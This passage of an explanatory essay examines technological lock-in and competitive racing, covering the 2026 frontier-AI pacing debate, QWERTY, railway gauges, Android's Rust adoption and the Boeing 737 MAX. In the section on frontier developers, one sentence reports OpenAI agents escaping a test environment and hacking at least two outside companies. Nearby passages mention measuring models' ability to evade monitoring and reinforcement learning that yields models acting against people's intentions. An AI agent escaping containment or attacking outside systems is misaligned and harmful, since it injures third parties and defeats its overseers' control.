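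The percentages are only as reliable as the model's assumptions. The model assumes that there is one race with one winner, that more safety always means less speed, and that no customer or regulator can reward safety. It also assumes that nobody learns anything during the race, so it contains no option value. The model explains why teams might take too few precautions, but it doesn't address whether they also become stuck with a dangerous design.

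*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which many sectors can adopt a more productive technology that may prove harmful, and society learns about the danger over time. Because adoption may be hard to reverse, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. If the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because being stuck with the technology becomes more dangerous as it improves.

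Without regulation, companies adopt new technology at the wrong pace because they do not bear all the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. In their 2023 working paper, they report that applying the same rule to every sector helps but is generally not enough. This makes sense if sectors differ in how much harm they can do, because a restriction strict enough for the most dangerous sector would be needlessly strict for the others. In this model, as in the case where the company valued committing at 38, adoption can go wrong even when no company fears being overtaken.

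### When competition favours safety

Competition can also reward caution. Suppose customers in the invented example would bear the whole loss of 100 and knew about the 30% chance of a flaw. They would pay 30 less for an untested design. A company that had tested its design and could prove it sound would get the full price, and a rival that rushed out an untested one would win fewer customers. If this brought q below 27%, waiting would be more profitable even in a race.

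For this to work, buyers must be able to see the difference in safety and care enough to pay for it. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option in the 1950s, only about 2% of buyers took them. Buyers also have little reason to pay for protection for somebody else. A business can see whether an AI agent deletes its files, and may change supplier if it does. It is less likely to pay extra for a model that is harder for strangers to use in cyberattacks on others.

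Companies compete for staff as well as customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few had done so, Amodei reports, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it conflicts with caution in one respect, because it works best for the leading company, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

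The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the recruitment story plausible but considers Anthropic's "top" far too low. Recruits may also exaggerate how much they care about a practice to fit in. Even on Amodei's account, this kind of competition spreads practices that rivals can copy easily. It supports a practice much less if adopting it would delay a company by several months.

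### What frontier developers say about the pressure

On July 28, 2026, employees of several frontier developers described this pressure in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei, all from companies building frontier models. The signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, according to the text reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a pause.

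The signatories have felt this pressure themselves, but they also have an interest in how people see it, because blaming competition makes a company's own speed look less like a choice. A company can also sometimes stop even when its competitors don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training that summer after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. The incident made the danger of continuing more obvious, and for a while this outweighed the disadvantage of losing time.

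Anthropic's offers to act alone are more informative than its statements about the pressure. In September, Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but left limits on the pace of progress to agreement between companies. In November, he proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable new model to help improve future models. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days as an experiment, as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The company also postponed pretraining its next model by about six weeks.

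The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days fits the prisoner's dilemma, since a company prefers a longer wait if its rivals must wait too. But there are other possible explanations. Anthropic calls the 14 days a first small step and may lengthen it. Anthropic may also gain from a shared limit, because a rule that slows every company equally could help the leader keep its lead. In September, Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

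Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that even the longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, would delay the full automation of AI research by only about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay them by about 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively, and the postponed pretraining would delay them by only 2 or 3 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the delay would be short because researchers would continue to use the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Their figures come from the same forecasting group's model as Lifland's, so they are not independent confirmation. Lifland's group also favours a pause. Still, both estimates are far below the extra year or two that Amodei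 hoped for in September.

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out OpenAI's own proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, and they want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each limit. They also praise commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the proposal as a fancy way of having no limits. Much depends on who sets the limits and how anyone would measure them.

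A week earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) had proposed *perplexity*, or equivalently *pretraining loss*, as a measure. It shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures while admitting that they would help competitors see where the company stood. In the race model above, knowing where competitors stand makes a disaster more likely. But the teams in that model cannot make agreements, and real developers could hardly agree on a limit without a measure that each can check.

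Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing its figures too, and offered to collaborate, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan points out that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Developers could also make their loss look worse while barely reducing what a model can do.

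Kaplan's last objection is that if a speed limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which it trains models) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan proposes tracking loss together with a model's abilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

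## What laboratory experiments and market histories show about lock-in

In Arthur's model, buyers cannot agree to move together to the better technology, and in the investment examples, managers ignore money they have already spent. Laboratory experiments can test both assumptions under controlled conditions. Market histories lack such controls, but they involve much larger sums and run for decades.

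### Groups choosing between two platforms

Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, studied the keyboard problem in the laboratory. They put 80 participants into groups of four, each with two players of one type and two of another, like buyers and sellers. Each market lasted 15 periods, and players chose a platform in every period. For the first five periods, only one platform was open, usually the worse one. Players gained from sharing a platform with the other type and lost a little from sharing it with a competitor of their own type.

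Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, reprint the payoffs. In one version, a player earned the following in each period, after paying the platform's fee:

| Who else is on the player's platform | Better platform | Worse platform |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 |
| One player of the other type | 7 | 5 |
| Both players of the other type, no competitor | 10 | 8 |
| Everybody | 9 | 7 |

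If all four players are on the worse platform, each earns 7, and anyone who leaves alone earns 1. In theory, a group could stay there permanently, even though each player would earn 9 if all four moved together.

Hossain and Morgan ran 60 laboratory markets, and none got stuck on the worse platform. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* reprints a passage in which they write that "the market always manages to solve the QWERTY problem". According to HKUST (2010), Hossain's university, the better platform won whether it was cheaper or more expensive than its rival, though it needed four periods to reach 90% of the market when it was more expensive. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of getting stuck lies more in theorists' minds than in real markets.

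That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. The players could see from the payoffs which platform was better. Only four people had to move, and any of them could move back in the next period. Above all, they had no training to repeat or equipment to replace, so switching costs, which define lock-in, were zero apart from the risk of moving alone. The experiment is good evidence against one version of the theory, in which a head start and people's expectations are enough to keep everybody on the worse design.

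Even that result was fragile. Heggedal and Helland first repeated the experiment with 48 Norwegian students and got nearly the same outcome. For another 60 students, they raised one payoff from 8 to 19. A player earned it by being on the worse platform with both members of the other type and no competitor. The change should not have mattered to a calculating player, because the worse platform was already the best choice in that situation. Yet the better platform's share stayed below 30% for the last ten periods. Players who had once earned the large payoff seem to have kept returning to the worse platform to try to earn it again.

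These groups did not settle on the worse platform either. In the last of three markets, 27% of their players switched platforms from one period to the next, compared with 4% of players with the original payoffs. This was more a failure to coordinate than lock-in. But Heggedal and Helland also found that a head start for the worse platform had a lasting effect, reducing the probability of choosing the better one by 9 percentage points with the original payoffs and 11 with the altered ones.

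Groups have got stuck with a worse option in other experiments too. In *Adoption of a New Payment Method* (Arifovic, Duffy and Jiang, 2017), participants played buyers and sellers who could adopt a new way to pay. Everyone would have been better off if all had adopted it, but sellers had to pay a fixed fee to accept it. A market could end up with either the new method or the old one, depending on the size of the fee and what the participants did.

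*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) studied groups whose members gradually came to prefer a different norm but were penalized for departing from the majority. A model in which people switch once enough others have predicted the outcome in 96% of groups. When participants could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted.

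Moving to a new platform also requires someone to switch first. In the experiment reported in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin, 2016), switching was irreversible and each player had private information about how much the new platform was worth to them. Players readily followed others who had switched but were more reluctant to lead than theory predicts. A company considering a safer design that needs new suppliers and customers is in much the same position as a potential first mover.

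### Users who prefer the design they learned

A single user can become attached to a worse design without any coordination problem. Murray (2004), in *The Role of Skill-Based Habits of Use in Consumer Choice*, had participants look up information on a website nine times. They then did the task once with a new interface, which people in earlier tests had judged superior. When they chose an interface for a final task, 62% went back to the one they had practised. (The thesis gives the number of participants as both 82 and 92.)

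People who had been free to choose between two interfaces during practice were more likely to choose the old interface later than people who had been allowed to use only one, about half of whom did so. Murray had expected this attachment to be strongest in the restricted group, and explains the result by suggesting that people resent having their choice restricted. A company that forces customers to learn its product may therefore be less likely to keep them than a company they chose.

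Mistakes weakened the attachment too. In another of Murray's experiments, with two equally good interfaces, 70% of people who made no errors while learning the first one stayed with it, compared with 52% of those who did make errors. Because a harder interface caused more errors, the extra work of learning it did not make people more attached to it. In *Explaining Cognitive Lock-In*, Murray and Häubl (2007) built a theory of consumer habits on experience, errors and the goal a person has in mind when choosing.

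Switching in this experiment required a few minutes of practice, so the result shows that even a tiny investment can matter when the improvement is also small. It provides little evidence about improvements as large as preventing a serious accident.

### Money already spent and ideas already seen

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine running an aircraft company that had spent $10 million on a plane that radar could not detect. The project was 90% complete when a competitor began selling a plane that was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the remaining money to finish the project. A second group read about the same competitor but was told of no earlier spending. Only 10 of 60 in that group would have spent the company's last $1 million of research funds on a radar-evading plane.

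In a field experiment from the same article, Arkes and Blumer arranged for randomly chosen buyers of season tickets at a university theatre to get a discount. Buyers who paid full price attended an average of 4.1 of the first five plays, while those with a discount attended about 3.3. Attendance did not differ significantly in the second half of the season, which suggests that the effect of past spending fades.

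In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw found that responsibility for a decision matters as well as money. Business students learned how an earlier choice to give one of a company's two divisions extra research funds had turned out, then divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail gave the same division about $13 million. Students gave it between $8 million and $9.5 million if someone else had made the failed choice or if the division had done well.

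Later research supports the general finding but suggests that the effect is often smaller than in the aircraft example. In the *Many Labs* replication project, Klein and colleagues (2014) asked more than 6,000 people whether they would go to a football match in freezing weather. People were more willing to go if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free, but only by about 0.3 standard deviations. For *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010) sold water disinfectant door to door in Zambia and found no sign that paying more made a household more likely to use it.

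The aircraft example also mixes money spent with closeness to completion. A project that has already used a lot of money is usually closer to completion, which can be a good reason to continue. When Conlon and Garland (1993) varied the two separately, people responded to how much of the project was complete, not to how much had been spent. But when Sleesman and colleagues (2012) pooled several decades of research in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, they found that both past spending and personal responsibility made people more likely to persist with a failing course of action.

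Engineers can also become attached to a design before anybody has spent money on it. In *Design Fixation* (1991), Jansson and Smith asked engineering students to design a spill-proof coffee cup without a straw or mouthpiece. Students who first saw an example with both were more likely to include these features in their own designs. Linsey and colleagues (2010) found a similar effect among engineering design teachers, who did not notice how much the example had influenced them. Fixation matters when asking whether a safer design was available, because a team may never think of the alternative it would need to compare with its own.

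Experiments with students playing for small stakes can show that a tendency exists and what makes it stronger, but not how often it decides what a company does. Heggedal and Helland's players earned about 196 Norwegian kroner for 75 minutes, slightly more than a research assistant's hourly wage. A company has accountants, more time and far more to lose, all of which should reduce mistakes. But its managers' careers also depend on earlier decisions, while no student in Staw's experiment could lose a job by admitting an error.

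Evidence from companies suggests that this second influence is real. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the Credit Window*, followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. Banks whose senior managers had changed were quicker to recognise bad loans and write them off. The new managers may have differed in other ways, and some may have written off loans to blame their predecessors. But writing off a loan does not require retraining customers, so switching costs do not explain the delay. If a design persists because of this same influence, a new manager may be enough for a company to abandon it.

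Companies can also reduce real switching costs, or governments can require them to. Kopczewski, Krawczyk and Kusztelak (2013), in *Enforced compatibility and control of switching costs in markets with network externalities*, had students act as both buyers and sellers. Making products compatible or cheaper to switch between helped buyers move to the cheaper product but did not change the sellers' pricing.

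### What the keyboard dispute settled

In his account of QWERTY, described earlier, David claimed that the order of events decided which keyboard won and that the winner was worse than an available alternative. The evidence for the first claim has held up better than the evidence for the second.

David based the second claim partly on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which appeared to show that a typist's higher speed on August Dvorak's keyboard would repay the cost of retraining within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that Dvorak, who held a patent on the layout, was a naval officer at the time and had probably been involved in the experiments. They preferred a 1956 study for the US government by Earle Strong, in which ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new keyboard. When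 these typists and a group of QWERTY typists then received further training, the QWERTY group improved more.

Strong's study was small, and later estimates do give Dvorak some advantage. Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite found an advantage of 2% to 6% at most, while the design researcher Donald Norman estimates about 10%. If Dvorak saved 4% of typing time and took 100 hours to learn, someone who types 200 hours a year would save 8 hours a year and need more than 12 years to recover the learning time. A full-time typist who types 1,000 hours a year would recover it in two and a half years, but only if every employer supplied a Dvorak keyboard. On these figures, most people are right to keep QWERTY, and Puffert accepts that the cost of switching would outweigh the benefit.

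Liebowitz and Margolis disputed David's account of how QWERTY won. They showed that typists using other keyboards had won well-known speed contests, so one QWERTY victory could hardly have decided the outcome. As Puffert notes, however, David had not given that contest much weight. David's explanation depended on typing schools, which taught touch typing on QWERTY first. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that manufacturers could have trained typists on their own machines, but they gave no evidence that manufacturers did so in the years that mattered. They also argued that fierce competition between manufacturers would have favoured the best keyboard. That is plausible, but competition would also have pushed manufacturers towards QWERTY if its main advantage was a supply of trained typists.

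Other researchers question whether the layout was an accident. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, argue that its inventors designed it deliberately and that it was highly efficient for the machines of its day. The BBC's *How did the qwerty keyboard become so popular?* traces the layout instead to telegraph operators, who needed Z near S and E because Z and SE sound the same in American Morse code. Either explanation would make QWERTY a sensible choice in the 1870s but would not explain why people still use it on phones, which have no typebars and receive no Morse.

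QWERTY is therefore good evidence that a design can outlast its original purpose by more than a century. It gives little support to the claim that lock-in does great harm, because even by Norman's estimate it is only about 10% less efficient than the alternatives. Many writers have drawn much larger conclusions from it. For example, Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) cites a Harvard Law Review article that used the keyboard to support the idea that pure luck decides who wins.

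The other textbook example, videocassettes, is even weaker. Sony's Betamax lost to JVC's VHS, although many people believed Betamax had the better picture. Buyers cared about recording time, and early Betamax cassettes were too short to record an American football game. Puffert thinks Liebowitz and Margolis showed that Betamax was not the better system for consumers. Film rental shops reinforced VHS's lead by stocking more films for it, but only after VHS was well ahead.

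### Railway gauges and coal wagons

A bad standard could do more harm to railways. According to Puffert, the greatest cost came from other engineers choosing different gauges, more than from Stephenson choosing a narrow one. From the late 1830s, engineers who wanted more powerful locomotives built broader lines in several parts of the world. Better locomotive designs soon removed most of the advantage, but the broad track remained. In the 1860s a second group of engineers chose narrow gauges, which allowed sharper curves in mountains. By the 1870s North America had six gauges in wide use. Wherever two of them met, passengers and freight had to change trains, or the railway had to change the wheels.

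The people who made these choices were building local lines and did not foresee how much traffic would later cross between regions. Few of them were careless, so most of the resulting loss is what Liebowitz and Margolis call second-degree path dependence, in which a choice that was reasonable given what was known at the time later proves inferior.

Railways could convert to a different gauge where the benefits were large and the owners could agree. Those in the southern United States had mostly used a gauge of 5 feet. In 1886 their managers agreed on a date, and over about two days workers moved one rail inwards on more than 11,000 miles of track. They had prepared for months by driving new spikes and adapting wheels. Britain's Great Western Railway kept its broad gauge for more than half a century, until 1892.

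Elsewhere, regions with different gauges had grown too large to convert easily before the value of a common gauge became clear. Australia and Argentina still have three regional gauges each. Spain's gauge differs from France's, and the cost of that difference grew as Spain's economy became part of the European Union's, but Spain has put off conversion because it would cost an estimated $5 billion. Puffert finds that every region that did settle on a common gauge settled on one of the earliest. No important region has replaced its historical gauges with one that engineers would choose today.

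British coal wagons show more clearly how ownership can keep a bad design in use. Collieries owned many of the small wagons that Veblen complained about in 1915, and railways had to carry them at fixed rates or pay the owners substantial compensation. A railway would save little until most of the old wagons were gone. Puffert cites research by the historian Peter Scott, who estimated that larger wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of 24% a year on the investment. Scott also found that few customers benefited from the small deliveries that another historian, Van Vleck, had cited in defence of the small wagons. The wagons lasted until the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries after the Second World War.

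This case comes close to the market failure that Liebowitz and Margolis call third-degree path dependence. Whether it qualifies depends on what it would have cost to change the ownership rules earlier, which Scott did not estimate. A railway that owned all its wagons could have begun replacing them at once, which suggests that a company can start replacing an unsafe design sooner if it doesn't need others to agree.

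Harm to neighbours can also lock in a design. Puffert describes research by Cowan and Gunby on farmers who could control pests with chemicals or partly with predatory insects. Chemicals drifting from a nearby field kill these insects, so a farmer cannot easily switch methods alone. The farmers who did switch sometimes had little choice, because a new pest had arrived or the old ones had become resistant to the chemicals.

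### Clean and dirty car patents

Case histories are easy to choose selectively. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016) looked for path dependence across a whole industry. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied about 3,400 companies and individual inventors with patents on car engines between 1965 and 2005. They counted electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology as clean and the internal combustion engine as dirty, and compared how each patent holder responded to fuel prices in the countries where it did business.

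A 10% rise in fuel prices, including tax, was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. Companies with 10% more past clean patents produced about 3% more new clean ones, and those with 10% more past dirty patents produced 5% to 6% more new dirty ones. Companies also patented more clean technology in places where other inventors had already done so.

The researchers estimated that if fuel prices were 40% above their 2005 level, the total stock of clean patents would overtake the stock of dirty patents in about 15 years. That estimate assumes that companies would respond to a large, lasting price rise as they had to smaller ones. The evidence for the effect of past patenting is also less certain than the evidence for the effect of prices. A company may keep patenting engines because it has always employed engine specialists, or because its managers like engines,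 and the study's controls can only partly separate these causes from the effect of past patents.

Even so, the result is more useful than another story about keyboards, because it measures both how strongly past choices influence later ones and what it takes to overcome that influence. However, patents don't show which cars are on the road, since a company can change its research long before it closes a factory.

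### How Android escaped an unsafe design

Most of Android, Google's operating system for phones, was originally written in C and C++, languages that let a program read or write memory it should not touch. Attackers can use such errors to steal data or take control of a phone. Programmers had known about the problem for decades, but rewriting tens of millions of lines of working code would have been very expensive and would have introduced new mistakes.

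In 2021, Google began to support Rust in Android. Rust's compiler (the program that turns code into instructions for the machine) rejects most memory errors before the code runs. Google's programmers then wrote more and more of their new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages, and left most of the old code alone. Memory errors made up 76% of the security flaws found in Android in 2019, 35% in 2022, and 24% in 2024. Google reported in *Rust in Android* (2025) that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of memory-related flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024.

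In *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source*, Vander Stoep and Rebert (2024), of Google, explain why new code could make so much difference while the old code stayed in use. Most flaws are in new or recently changed code, because people find and fix the flaws in older code over time. They estimate that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code.

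Suppose that each year's new code adds 100 memory flaws, and that people find and fix half of the remaining flaws every two years. The number of unfixed flaws then settles at about 340. If all new code is safe from then on, about 170 remain after two years, 85 after four and 43 after six, even if nobody rewrites any old code. A company that rewrote its oldest code first would be replacing the part with the fewest flaws left.

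Google has an interest in presenting its strategy as a success, and better testing and other protections probably account for some of the fall. But the difference between the languages is too large for these factors to explain the whole fall. In the 2025 article, Google estimates that its Rust code has about 1,000 times fewer memory flaws per line than its C and C++ code. It had found one potential flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust and fixed it before release. Some of the old code handles riskier tasks, which may exaggerate the gap.

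The change also saved time. Google reports that its programmers had to undo Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and that Rust changes spent 25% less time in review. Once programmers had learned Rust and built the tools for it, a team in a hurry had a reason besides safety to use it. In the race models described earlier, by contrast, more safety always means less speed.

Google could move gradually because new components in Rust can exchange data with old ones in C++, whereas a railway cannot lay one mile of track at a new gauge and run the same trains over it. Google also controlled the code and could tell its programmers what to use, while Britain's railways needed the consent of collieries that gained little from the change. Lock-in therefore lasts longest where old and new parts cannot work together and where many owners must pay before any of them benefits. It has ended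 where there was a common owner, an agreed date for switching, a higher price for keeping the old design, or a way to connect old parts to new ones. Knowing that a better design exists has rarely been enough. Veblen mocked the coal wagons in 1915, and the railways ran them for another three decades.

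## Case study of the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing could replace the 737 without anyone else's consent, unlike Britain's railways, which needed the collieries to agree before they could replace the old coal wagons. In early 2011 Boeing's managers expected to replace the 737 with an entirely new aircraft, but by that summer they had committed the company to putting new engines on the old one. They kept to that choice for years while engineers, test pilots and regulators raised doubts about parts of it.

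Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The committee's Democratic staff, then the majority staff, collected about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines and others, and conducted two dozen interviews. Because the staff chose which emails to quote and argue that the regulatory system needs repair, the report's dates, contracts and quotations are more reliable than its interpretation of people's motives.

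### How Boeing came to keep the 737

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. The following month, James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, told employees that Boeing would probably not fit new engines to the 737. He saw no compelling business case for doing so and preferred a new small aircraft, which might appear towards the end of the decade. Boeing had been considering a replacement since 2005 under the name Project Yellowstone.

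American Airlines had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade. That spring, according to a New York Times account that the House committee cites, its chief executive, Gerard Arpey, called Boeing's chief executive, Jim McNerney, to say that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. Boeing would have to offer something similar soon or lose the business. On July 20, American ordered 260 aircraft of the A320 family, including 130 neos. It also committed to 100 existing 737s and 100 with new engines, a version Boeing had not yet formally approved. Boeing launched that version on August 30 with commitments for 496 aircraft from five airlines.

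Boeing could probably have afforded to develop a new aircraft, so cost alone does not seem to explain its decision to put new engines on the 737. By the estimates given earlier, new engines were about $7 billion cheaper than a new aircraft. The credit-rating agency Moody's later estimated Boeing's profit on each MAX at $12 million to $15 million, so 470 to 580 sales would have covered the difference. Boeing had more than 3,600 orders by the time the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. It also spent $43.1 billion on buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019.

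Boeing was shorter of time than of money. The first MAX carried passengers in May 2017, probably some years before a new aircraft could have, and airlines could have signed with Airbus in the meantime. Boeing had reason to fear losing customers, since Airbus got 57% of American Airlines' order even after Boeing switched to re-engining the 737. However, one airline's divided order is weak evidence of how much of the whole market Boeing would have lost by waiting, and airlines with thousands of 737 pilots had other reasons to stay. Boeing was also responding to Airbus rather than pre-empting it, because Airbus had already launched the A320neo.

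### How a low aircraft came to need new software

When Boeing designed the 737, passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage by hand, so a low aircraft was convenient. The low design left little room for bigger engines. The engines on the 737 NG, the generation before the MAX, had casings with flattened bottoms and cleared the ground by only 17 inches, compared with 28 on Boeing's newer 787. To fit the MAX's still larger engines, Boeing lengthened the nose gear by about 8 inches and mounted the engines further forward and higher.

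This changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. When the MAX's nose was already high, extra thrust pushed it higher. In a tight turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots also felt the control column's resistance decrease as they pulled back, which the rules do not allow. Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem.

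Boeing then turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down when the angle of attack was high. The first version worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

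The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down, and push it down again after the pilots corrected it. Such faults were not rare, since the sensors stick out from the fuselage and can be hit. Bloomberg counted at least 140 cases on US aircraft since the early 1990s in which birds, jetways or other equipment had damaged the sensors.

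People at Boeing noticed the danger at several points:

- In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within 4 seconds.
- In December 2015, an engineer asked by email whether the failure of a single sensor could set MCAS off.
- In June 2016, after MCAS had repeatedly worked against a test pilot, an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought not, except that a pilot could fight the system and end up with the stabiliser far out of position.

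Both crashes happened much as these people had described. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 caused MCAS to activate more than 20 times, and the aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after take-off.

### The promise of no simulator training

Airlines wanted pilots to be able to fly both an older 737 and a MAX on the same day. The FAA grades the training that pilots need for a new version of an aircraft from Level A, which may only involve reading a bulletin, to Level E, which requires a full flight simulator or a real aircraft. Level B allows lectures or computer lessons followed by a short test. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer of the MAX, told the House committee's staff that Level B was a "design objective" of the programme.

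Boeing made a financial commitment to limiting pilot training for the MAX before it knew what the aircraft would need. In December 2011, almost a year before the simulator test of MCAS, it signed a contract to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX delivered if pilots could not fly the MAX and the 737 NG interchangeably. If the FAA required a simulator or more than 10 hours of training, Boeing would also pay for the training beyond 10 hours. By January 2017, Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on another 191, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and $391 million, plus the training costs.

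This contract may have influenced the engineers less than it appears. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the programme's general manager, said they had been largely unaware of it. Boeing could also have afforded to pay $1 million per aircraft, since its profit on each was at least $12 million.

A shortage of simulators was probably a bigger obstacle. Even in January 2020 there were only 34 full MAX simulators worldwide, and American Airlines had one for its 4,200 Boeing 737 pilots. If two pilots shared each three-hour session and the simulator ran for 20 hours a day, training them all would take 315 days. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, warned managers in February 2015 that any training requirement above Level B would be "unrecoverable" for some airlines because of the shortage. But airlines had little reason to buy simulators that Boeing had promised they would not need,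 so the promise contributed to the shortage, which in turn made the promise hard to break.

At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system, but to keep calling it MCAS among themselves. A colleague authorised to act for the FAA approved the plan. In July 2014, two years before the FAA decided the matter, Boeing announced that 737 NG pilots would not need a simulator course to fly the MAX.

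On the morning of March 30, 2016, the programme's leaders approved the more powerful version of MCAS. About three hours later, Forkner asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the change, agreed. The House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the change. In August, the FAA provisionally approved Level B training and estimated that about two hours of computer lessons would be enough.

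Some foreign airlines wanted more pilot training. Forkner complained in a June 2017 message that Lion Air might need simulator training, and emails show that he talked at least one airline out of it.

Boeing replies that it told regulators about MCAS by name many times, sometimes calling it new, and that FAA staff saw the more powerful version during flight tests. Teal and Leverkuhn defended the training objective as a safety measure, arguing that a pilot who flies two versions of the 737 in one day should not have to keep remembering which one it is. This is a good reason to make the two versions handle alike, but pilots should still be told about the software that does this, because they must cope when it fails. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that pilots should have practised such failures in a simulator.

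The House committee quotes two technical inquiries that support its main facts. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other. It also found that Boeing had failed to update some certification documents after making MCAS more powerful. The panel thought a fuller account would probably have led to a special review, which would have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots use to raise or lower the nose.

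Indonesia's investigators concluded that pilots who did not know about MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim, although MCAS moves the stabiliser faster.

These inquiries show that regulators and pilots knew too little. The evidence that Boeing wanted to avoid costs comes mainly from internal messages that the House committee obtained. Even the committee's staff say it is difficult to know whether Boeing intended to deceive or merely showed poor judgement.

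### Why an amended certificate favoured old parts

A manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft can ask the FAA to amend the existing certificate instead of issuing a new one. The modified aircraft must in principle meet the current rules, but the manufacturer can ask for an exception for parts of the aircraft that the change does not affect, or where meeting a rule would be impractical or would not materially improve safety.

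The MAX was the twelfth aircraft Boeing derived from the original 737. Boeing listed 201 significant differences from the previous model, and in July 2012 the FAA ruled that the current rules applied unless it granted an exception.

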